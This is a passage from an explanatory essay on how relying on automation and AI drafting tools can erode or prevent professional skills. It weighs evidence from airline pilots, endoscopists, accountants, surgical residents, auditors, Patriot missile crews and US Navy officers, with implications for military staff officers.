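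The experiments also used older models. Kestin's students and Bastani's pupils used GPT-4, and the programmers used GPT-4o through a chat window. Better models would make fewer errors, but they might also give people less reason to stay alert. Yao cites a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that carry out whole tasks. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing a single question to the AI, rereading the instructions and rewording it, and the researchers think this work may have taught them something. A lieutenant whose agent reads forty reports overnight and leaves her a finished draft wouldn't have to write any questions.

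## Skilled people whose abilities faded: pilots, endoscopists and accountants

A lieutenant who drafts by hand learns mostly from the sergeant who corrects her, and the sergeant learned the work before GenAI.mil existed. If a model now drafts for him too, he may slowly lose the skills he would have taught her. The trials with novices can't show whether this happens, because most of the people in them had little skill to lose. Pilots, doctors and accountants provide better evidence because many of them have worked for years with a machine that took over part of a job they already knew.

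MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people keep skills, describes skill loss as especially common in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. It is also common among operators of automated systems, who seldom need to work by hand. An officer who checks AI drafts in peacetime is in both situations.

### Airline pilots without their computers

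Pilots lose some flying skills faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. They had become significantly worse at the mental work of recalling procedures, tracking which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and doing arithmetic.

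Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year, so they were out of practice only with the parts of the job computers had taken over. All 16 said their early training had included plenty of flying by hand. Eleven still sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer.

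The pilots' hand-flying had held up. They flew an arrival and an approach with and without the automatic aids, and kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude about equally well, allowing for chance. The exception was when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. Pilots who steered by hand while following the flight director got the speed wrong on 12 of 32 assignments, compared with 2 of 32 for those who used only the basic instruments, so some automation was evidently worse than none during that maneuver. Casner and colleagues describe these skills as generally showing a degree of "rustiness".

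Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the route, and none had practised this recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below the minimum altitude. Four failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these mistakes.

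The pilots had trouble looking at the chart at the right moment, working out where they were and asking what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work."

Each pilot also faced three instrument faults in the simulator, after the researchers had secretly disabled the system that warns of them. In the first two, the instruments on the other side of the cockpit still worked, so the pilot only had to look across. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

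| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not check the other altimeters, which would have shown what it was. All five of those pilots strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who did check. Noticing and checking seem to be separate habits. The sergeant in the earlier example made the same mistake as those five pilots by saying that the bridging company's march was a little fast and then approving the summary anyway.

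Pilots who said that their airline's refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots in such training may practice a few familiar faults without becoming prepared for strange ones. Tests with planted fabrications could likewise prepare reviewers only for familiar kinds of fabrication.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if they don't. If they are right, today's majors could keep their knowledge by questioning the AI drafts they review closely. But pilots whose minds wandered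 in the simulator may just have been inattentive that day, and inattentive pilots make mistakes however well they remember their training.

The study is also weaker evidence of decline than of current performance. Casner and colleagues had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers and no comparison group who had flown without computers. All 16 pilots reported thorough training in navigation, and the researchers inferred from this that they had once been better at it. Some of the gap between steering and navigating may therefore have been there all along.

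Planning a flight is more like preparing an estimate than flying is, because the planner works out times, distances and fuel in advance. Volz, in *Cognitive skill degradation*, argues that such skills may fade as physical ones do if software does the planning and pilots stop practising. To test this, Volz, Yang and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, set up an experiment in which participants did flight-planning calculations. They randomly assigned participants to work by hand, use an automated aid or alternate between the two, and expected the aid to cause a large decline over time. That expectation, like Bainbridge's prediction, is not evidence. The design is more useful, because random assignment can separate the effect of the tool from differences between people, which Casner's study could not do. The same experiment could be run with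 logistics officers calculating fuel, with hardly any change.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected while the captain was resting. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed until it stalled, and the crew never recovered it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes French investigators, who wrote that the crew's failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse until the "total loss of cognitive control".

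Writers on automation often cite the Air France 447 crash as a case of deskilling, and some of it fits. The copilots noticed and announced that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, much like the simulator pilots who saw a fault and did not follow it up. The third fault in the simulator was also a blocked airspeed system. However, 14 of Casner's 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, while the Air France copilot raised it. The simulator pilots were far more experienced, knew they were being tested, and were not in danger. According to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, the investigators attributed the copilot's excessive inputs to the startle effect and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected, and said that a lack of training in high-altitude handling made the problem worse.

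The investigators found no convincing evidence that training had "correctly developed and maintained" the crew's skills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots, poor training* (2012). They did not say whether the copilots had lost those skills or never had them. If training never developed a skill, the pilot is like the lieutenant who has never drafted an estimate. If the airline failed to maintain it, he is like the colonel. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, according to Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, and neither copilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The crash was therefore at least partly a case of never-skilling.

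It is also unclear how far the pilots' abilities were to blame. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a 2023 acquittal, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and holding them "solely and entirely responsible". AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted. Both companies plan to appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). The accident shows how little time a person may have to discover that he lacks a skill, though a single accident with this many causes can't show how fast skills fade. A reviewer usually has more time, but no alarm alerts her to a fabrication.

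### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark anything in the video that looks like a growth. Doctors are judged partly on their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, which gives researchers a measure of skill that staff work lacks.

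Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI once they had started working with it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection system in late 2021, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study included only the 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

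The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in about 145. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist's review of the study, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the true fall. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They found cancer in six of the earlier patients and eight of the later ones, too few to compare.

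A before-and-after study has no group of similar doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the workload also changed, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, counting those done with it. Tired doctors with less time per patient might well miss more. Zhou adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. Hurrying the withdrawal would lower a doctor's detection rate even if they had lost no skill.

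The patients also differed, but in a way that makes the result look slightly stronger. The later group had more men (45 per cent against 38), who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found more. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 27 per cent lower after the AI arrived, and 31 per cent lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and age. Unrecorded differences could still have pushed the figure in either direction.

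Osmani asks whether doctors with nearly three decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. The evidence from pilots supports the second explanation. Spotting an adenoma is a visual skill that these doctors had practised thousands of times, and pilots retained that sort of practised skill while others faded. A doctor who uses an AI that marks growths may learn to wait for the mark, and may keep waiting when the AI is off. That would be closer to automation complacency than to deskilling.

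A hospital could test the two explanations cheaply. If the doctors had changed their habits, a reminder to search the whole bowel should restore their detection rate almost at once. If they had lost skill, recovery should take weeks of unaided practice, as Greengrass predicts for anyone relearning something. Budzyń and colleagues did not retest the doctors, so their data fit either explanation.

### Letters from critics, and three years in Japan

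In one of three letters to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as examining folds of the bowel that the camera would otherwise miss. They considered this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure what the doctors did with the attention they saved. An army that made the same claim about officers who draft less would have to show what those officers had become better at.

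In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited research by Troya and colleagues, who tracked doctors' eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos and found that their eyes travelled less far across the picture when AI was running. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors look for the AI's marks instead of growths, and worry that trainees will never develop an expert's way of searching. Kyle Lam raised a similar worry about less experienced doctors. The eye-tracking study measured the effect of AI only while it was running, so it suggests a possible mechanism for a later decline in skill but doesn't show that one occurs.

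Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study could only generate hypotheses, and called for trials. They also noted that randomised trials usually compare colonoscopies done with and without AI, often by the same doctors. If using AI has made those doctors worse at working without it, the comparison exaggerates what the AI adds. The Pentagon would make the same mistake if it tested GenAI.mil in 2030 by comparing officers using the tool to the same officers working without it. A fair comparison would need officers who had kept drafting without AI.

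The main evidence against deskilling comes from Japan, where Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years as they did some examinations with AI and others without. Detection rates rose with the AI and stayed up in the examinations without it, especially among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. Okumura and colleagues think the doctors may have learned from the AI. A three-year study is a much better test of gradual loss than a three-month one, and this result fits the finding that call-centre workers stayed faster when their assistant went down.

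In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without AI but only 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. They suggest that the AI's marks may draw doctors' attention to tiny, harmless growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues respond that these percentages represent 31 and 16 cancers respectively, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, a size doctors hardly need AI to see. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way.

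The reply is more persuasive on that point than on chance, since a difference this large would rarely arise by luck. But the exchange concerns how well doctors see with the tool on, and does not challenge the finding that they did not get worse with it off. The study's design weakens that finding, because the doctors used AI in some examinations throughout. Okumura and colleagues therefore could not cleanly separate what the doctors had learned from the tool from ordinary improvement over three years. They also wrote that existing studies differ too much in length, patients and method to allow a definite conclusion about deskilling.

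*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that experienced doctors may partly protect themselves from losing their skills. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used a detection system. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert and found the system reassuring. Those in mid-career searched for themselves and used the AI as a second check, and most of those late in their careers had switched it off because the false alarms distracted them. The sample is very small, and Barkun and colleagues call the results preliminary. If the pattern is real, the heaviest users have the least experience to fall back on. It would also make the Polish result more puzzling, because doctors with 28 years' experience should have paid the AI the least attention.

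The same interviews suggest a risk for reviewers. A colonel who finds an AI drafting tool useless may stop using it and keep his own skill, but his lieutenants will go on using it, and he may understand less and less about how they produce the drafts he reviews.

### An accounting firm switches off its software

Accountants work with documents and rules, as staff officers do, and one firm lost its software without having planned for what followed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews, mostly at a company it calls AccComp, which keeps the books of other businesses in northern Europe. AccComp also tracks the value of its clients' assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. Tax rules count this loss differently from the ordinary accounts. The small differences add up over the years, and if nobody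 keeps track of them, the error becomes very hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did all this. Accountants entered an item's cost and how it should lose value, and the program calculated the rest and printed a report that matched the tax office's form. It worked flawlessly, and questions from the tax office almost stopped. An accountant with 15 years at the firm recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". When the tax office did query something, another accountant copied the program's suggested answer into her reply.

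The company had recognized some of the danger. It made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, and the program could show the reasoning behind its figures. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one tuned out during training because she assumed the software already handled the content. Managers encouraged but did not require the others to attend outside courses, and never tested what they knew.

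After seven years, AccComp dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. The managers did not know how much the staff relied on it, and the one accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not add up. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two sets of rules, because the program had always done it and the accountants had not known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the software to trace the error and correct the tax reports.

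An accountant who forgets how to do a calculation can look up the method in an afternoon, but only if they remember that the calculation exists. Similarly, reviewers in a staff section who forgot that a check existed would fail to ask questions such as where the dawn drone photograph had gone.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the process as a circle. When a program works well, people stop checking it and forget how to do the work. The work then seems harder, so they rely on the program more. Managers see only faster output, so they have no reason to pay for practice. AccComp discovered the loss of skill because it removed the software for unrelated reasons. An army that never switched off its model could go years without discovering a similar loss.

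The study covers one firm, and the researchers arrived after the damage was done. They relied mainly on what the accountants remembered and never measured anyone's skill. People who have just had an embarrassing year may exaggerate how much they once knew. The evidence of the errors does not depend on memory, though, because the tax office and the clients found the errors independently.

### Which skills go first

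The evidence from pilots and accountants suggests that people keep longest the skills they have practised until they are automatic, and sooner forget what to do next and what to check. If so, the colonel who has not drafted for twelve years would still lay out a five-part estimate in the right order but would forget some of the questions behind it. Writing an estimate takes almost no hand-eye skill, so most of what an officer needs is the kind of knowledge that faded in pilots. The endoscopists fit this pattern only if they had changed their habits but kept their skill.

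Fabrications by AI models may slow reviewers' loss of expertise. AccComp's accountants never noticed an error in its program, so nothing prompted them to check it. A model that occasionally invents an interrogation report gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, if they catch the fabrication, though that reason weakens as models improve.

The enemy also changes faster than the tax law the accountants stopped keeping up with, which changed every year. An analyst who stops reading raw reports on a brigade that moves every night could lose her picture of the enemy in weeks, but her understanding of how brigades work might last for years. Reading the reports again would soon restore her picture of the enemy. Nobody has measured how quickly analysts lose either one.

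None of this evidence tests never-skilling directly, since nearly all of these people learned the work before they used automated tools. Casner and colleagues state that their findings assume pilots first master the skill, and warn that any future cut in basic training might invalidate those findings.

Two of AccComp's accountants are a partial exception. Both joined the department around when the program arrived, and although they knew the ordinary cases, they had not learned the work as deeply as their older colleague. Their experience bears on the last premise of the four-step argument, that nothing later in a career makes up the shortfall. Once the program was gone, they had to learn the work. The accountants worked backwards from old files to see how the software had reached its figures, studied the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments. Managers ran workshops on example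 cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, skills were clearly improving, and one of the two accountants said the whole process had become clearer to her.

So people can learn on the job, well into a career, what a tool had let them skip. At AccComp, this took complaints from clients, the removal of the tool, compulsory training and many months. The company also had written rules, old files with correct answers, a head of department who had kept her own skill, and consultants who knew the work. A division whose majors had never learned to estimate would have old drafts to study, but it could not look up what the enemy had intended, and it would need to find somebody who still knew how to teach them.

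## Trainees who had little practice at the work they supervised

The pilots and endoscopists had mastered their work before machines took over part of it. Although none of them used a language model, surgical residents, auditors, missile crews and junior naval officers are more like a lieutenant who starts from AI drafts, because many of them got new equipment or shorter training before they had learned the job. In each case, at least ten years passed before anyone showed what the trainees had missed, which is about as long as a lieutenant takes to start checking other lieutenants' work.

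### Surgeons who stopped needing a second pair of hands

In an open operation, the senior surgeon needs help from a resident (a doctor training in a specialty). The resident first holds tissue out of the way, then does some of the stitching, and over several years takes on more of the operation while the senior surgeon watches. In robotic surgery, one surgeon at a console moves all the instruments, which leaves the resident with little to do. Although the robot makes no decisions, residents lost practice because the senior surgeon could operate without their help.

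*Shadow Learning* (2018), by Matt Beane of UC Santa Barbara, compared open and robotic operations at five hospitals over two years and drew on interviews with surgeons and trainees at 13 more. Residents learned open surgery well by taking a growing part in real operations, but the same approved methods failed most of them in robotic surgery. "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara.

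Staffing and fatigue explain little of this, since tired or overworked residents would have struggled with open surgery too. Beane also pointed out in The Conversation, where academics write for the public, that surgeons in several specialties had used robots widely for over a decade. If senior surgeons had been slow to hand over the controls only because they were still learning the robot, the problem should have faded as they gained confidence.

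His method provides good evidence of who held the instruments, but weaker evidence of how well anyone operated later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Robot-assisted surgery leaves new surgeons without crucial skills, study finds* reports that many new surgeons were unprepared to operate independently. That conclusion comes from observation and interviews, and comparing patients' results would test it better.

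A minority of residents did learn robotic surgery. In a talk transcribed by Amara, Beane said they did so "by breaking and bending rules". They took up robotic surgery in medical school at the expense of their general education, spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings, and found ways to struggle through live operations with little expert supervision. These residents closed the gap, but they became narrower doctors, and some patients were operated on by barely supervised trainees.

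Teaching hospitals have been slow to offer other trainees better training. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) mostly proposes games, virtual-reality lessons and a shared library of annotated surgical videos that its author and a colleague had only begun to build. American surgeons had already performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 per cent more than in 2012.

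An intelligence section could lose its training in the same way, without anyone deciding that lieutenants should learn less. A captain used to need a lieutenant to read forty reports before six in the morning. If a model can draft the summary and the captain can check it himself, the summary still arrives on time, but the lieutenant only watches and gets no practice at writing or correcting it.

### Auditors tested without their software

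Auditors check companies' accounts, which includes working out what could go wrong in a particular kind of business. An airline's auditor, for example, should think of fuel prices. Large firms give their auditors software that supports this work, and the programs differ in how much they leave to the user. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, examined the systems at five international firms and defined how "restrictive" each was, meaning roughly how far it limits what an auditor may do and in what order.

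Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, then tested long-time users of the audit support systems at three major firms. They took the software away and asked each auditor to list the main business risks common to clients in an industry the auditor knew. As predicted, auditors whose usual software gave little decision support listed more of the relevant risks.

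This test is narrow but relevant to reviewers. To notice that a summary has left out the drone photograph of the bridging company, a reviewer must know, without prompting, that there should be one. The auditors with the more supportive software were worse at this kind of unprompted recall.

The cause is much less clear than the result. Dowling and colleagues did not assign auditors to software at random, and with only three firms it is hard to separate the effect of a firm's software from the effects of its recruits, clients and other training. A firm might even choose more supportive software because its staff are weaker. A single test also cannot show whether auditors forgot the risks or never learned them. Dowling and colleagues call the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary, which seems right.

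By then the firms had used such systems for over a decade, but the difference emerged only when researchers asked auditors questions to answer without the software. Finished audits would not show it, because auditors have the software available at work.

The accounting industry knew about the problem but did not loosen its software in response. In *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, Dowling and Leech (2014) describe how one of the four largest accounting firms responded to stricter regulation by introducing a system that guides audit teams to follow the firm's method and the auditing standards. Intelligence managers could easily make the same choice. The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with its written standards, and a manager who has to show that every estimate meets those standards will like a tool that makes it difficult to depart from them.

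Some researchers have tried to change the software so that novices learn from it. *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* describes an experiment that arranged on-screen information the way experts organise it, and varied whether explanations appeared automatically or only on request. Whether to show explanations automatically is the more practical question, because the accountants at AccComp could open explanations for seven years and rarely did.

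### Eight months to qualify on Patriot

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly.

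Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was very pleased with it. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on the automation, and argued the point without success with the people who developed the system and its training.

Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them were friendly aircraft. In the first incident, the system classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence, and killed both men in the Tornado. Units then kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without shooting. Some days later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers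 to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised crew training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* why the drills had seemed adequate. Drills suit jobs with a fixed sequence, such as setting up the equipment, where an inspector can check each step against a standard. An air battle has no fixed sequence, and the crew must decide what to do next from ambiguous signs. Hawley and colleagues thought a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle.

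Units did run simulated battles, but much of this was what Hawley and colleagues call free play, in which trainees worked through a scenario without an expert to tell them what they had misjudged. They contrast it with deliberate practice, which is long, repeated work on particular skills under a coach who gives prompt feedback. The psychologist Donald Norman estimated that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Other researchers say 10,000. Hawley and colleagues compared Army crews with people in similar jobs to see how far short the Army fell.

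| Job | Time to full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (between airports) | 28 to 40 months |

Eight months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,400 hours, and a new officer would not have spent all of them practising. The enlisted operators spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance. The figures in the table do not show that longer training prevents accidents, because nobody compared accident rates. Hawley and colleagues say they are not claiming that the Israelis or the air traffic authorities have the right answer. Experts also disagree about what counts as an expert, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap in training time.

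Hawley and colleagues, drawing partly on Bainbridge, argue that automation also made the control station a poor place to learn. They cite Gary Klein's point that software which filters information for operators keeps novices from learning which signs go with which situations. They ask whether operators need to learn the job on a less automated system first, but leave the question to future research. The same question applies to staff lieutenants, who may need to learn to write from a blank page before they work from AI drafts, and the Patriot work does not settle it.

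Poor training was only part of the problem. Hawley's team blamed designers for automating whatever they could and leaving operators to watch. It also blamed crews for trusting the system too much, although the Army had encouraged that trust. Radar interference had produced the false missile, and the fatal order depended on which mode the batteries were in. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews with three times the training might well have fired too. The board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, saying he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair hindsight.

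Hawley's account also presents him as right and the Army as wrong. But others, including the board itself and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about the training. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

The training came into question only after three deaths, about 12 years after the earlier war, and the repairs were uneven. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting that requires operators to consent before the system fires. His team also ran a demonstration course for a working Patriot unit, in which expert soldiers taught through deliberate practice. The course went well, and units could then acquire the training equipment, but few people followed up on the method, which his team thought mattered most. Meanwhile, the Army's personnel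 system kept moving operators to other jobs before they became good at this one.

By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's classifications and practising incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley reported that their training was not substantially longer. Operators in tests still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making With the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that Army researchers have since developed for less experienced crews. Trevithick (2025) reports in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* that the Army calls Patriot its "most stressed force element" and plans four more battalions. The expansion will probably spread its experienced operators more thinly.

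### Computer lessons for naval officers

Until 2003, new officers on US Navy surface ships took a six-month course of classroom lessons and simulator sessions. The Navy then replaced it with educational software for officers to work through aboard their first ship. The Navy said the change saved about $50 million a year, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. New officers still learned to drive on the bridge of a real ship, but they arrived without the supervised practice earlier officers had received.

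In 2010 GAO warned that the Navy had no way to measure how the change had affected officers' performance. The Navy agreed to develop measures but did not. Late that year it returned to classrooms and simulators, again without assessing what officers had learned from the software.

In 2017 the Navy had four serious accidents at sea. Seventeen sailors died in two of them, when the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships. Two internal reviews produced 111 recommendations and listed officers' training and experience among many contributing factors. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Navy also concluded both collisions were avoidable and stemmed from failures of leadership aboard. Federal accident investigators also cited tired crews and, on the John S. McCain, confusing touch-screen steering controls. Because the collisions had so many causes, they are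 poor evidence about the effect of training alone.

The Navy then tested people, which it had not done in 2010. From January to March 2018, teams of three inspectors watched 164 junior officers handle a simulated ship. All the officers had recently qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the ship's safe navigation during a watch. The inspectors came from outside the officers' chain of command.

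| Inspectors' verdict | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Officials told GAO that the 29 probably should not have qualified, because they broke basic rules of ship-driving, among other problems. Many officers failed to act decisively when a collision was imminent, according to Navy Times (2018). Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who ordered the checks, called the results "sobering" in Stars and Stripes. The results do not describe the whole fleet. The Washington Times reports that ship commanders tried to send their most seasoned officers, but Brown refused because he wanted to test the most junior ones who had qualified.

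The officers who took the test were on their first tour at sea and had joined years after the Navy dropped the computer lessons, so those lessons don't explain their scores. They had taken the courses that followed. Before the collisions, those courses and a later one for returning officers required only 174 hours of ship-driving training in total. Practice at sea was also uneven. In 17 of 24 group discussions, officers told GAO that some of them got more time driving than others before they qualified. Ships in maintenance offered few chances to drive, and members of one group said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea.

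The software may have had an indirect effect. Officers who started with it between 2003 and 2010 had seven to fourteen years' service by 2017, about the stage when officers run a ship's departments and help train its newest members. If they had learned less, they had less to teach. But nobody has tested that group separately, so this is a guess.

To fix the problem, the Navy planned to raise required ship-driving training to 535 hours by 2021 and to spend about $467 million on simulators, courses and buildings by 2025. The software had saved perhaps $350 million over seven years. The planned spending makes that saving look much smaller, though the comparison is rough because the new money also has to fix problems the software didn't cause.

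It is harder to tell whether the changes worked. In 2019 the Navy gave the same test to a sample of 38 officers, who did no better than those tested in 2018, but they had taken their basic course before the changes. Officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training produces better commanding officers. The Navy also planned to replace the 2018 test with a different one, which Navy Times (2019) said would make progress since 2018 harder to measure. According to a later GAO update, the Navy repeated the fleet-wide check in April 2020 but planned to rely after that on ten checks spread over an officer's career.

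### What later experience repaired

The argument's fourth premise, that nothing later in a career makes up the shortfall, is false if read literally. The minority of surgical residents who found their own ways to learn did learn to use the robot. When the Navy tried out a new simulator course in 2018, it tested 18 students who had never served at sea, and some of them outperformed qualified officers with more than a year aboard ship. The students had an advantage, since they had just trained in simulators and took the test in one. But if a few weeks of instruction can match a year at sea, it would presumably also help officers who already have that year.

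The same result shows that experience alone may teach little. Those officers had stood watches and earned a qualification, and inspectors still had concerns about five in six of them. The auditors had used their firms' software for years in industries they knew. A staff officer could likewise spend ten years approving and briefing estimates without having to work one out herself.

The best test of the premise would follow people from a poor start to a senior job. The closest case is the naval officers who began with software, though the evidence about them is limited. In 2018 the Navy gave 256 department heads the ship-handling test that they must pass before they can command a ship. It allowed three attempts, where it had previously allowed unlimited retakes. Five officers, or 2 per cent, failed. Judging by their seniority, many of the 256 had probably started their careers with the software.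 If so, nearly all of those had learned enough ship-handling by then to pass, which counts against the premise.

This evidence is not very strong. Allowing three attempts is generous, the weakest officers may have left the Navy before they reached the test, and GAO did not report the results by type of early training. Gaps in early training are also easier to repair in a career at sea than in a career on a staff. A naval officer returns to the bridge as a department head and again as a captain, and takes a formal check along the way, while an intelligence officer writes less with each promotion. If she did not learn drafting as a lieutenant, the Army would have to create an opportunity for her to learn it as a major, when it has the most other work for her to do.

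Someone would also have to notice that she needed it. The junior naval officers had qualified and the Patriot crews were certified to enter the crew rotation, but only deaths or an outside researcher exposed what they could not do. A division is unlikely to get so clear a signal from its estimates, because there is no accident to investigate when an enemy does not cross the river.

Noticing the problem did not always fix it, either. After 2003 the Army had criticism from its own board, a training method that had worked in a demonstration, and Hawley to explain it, but in 2017 its Patriot operators were still moving to other jobs before they became proficient.

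## The dispute over AI in professional military education

A major who never learned to estimate as a lieutenant might still learn to at school. American officers leave their units several times in a career for professional military education, which includes a staff college for majors and a war college for some lieutenant colonels and colonels. Since April 2025 a few professors and officers have argued, mostly on the defence website War on the Rocks, about how much AI these students should use. They write about essays, seminars and exams, and hardly mention estimates. But the schools are the most likely place for officers to learn what they missed in their units, and students who also start from AI drafts there probably won't learn it.

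### Students near forty

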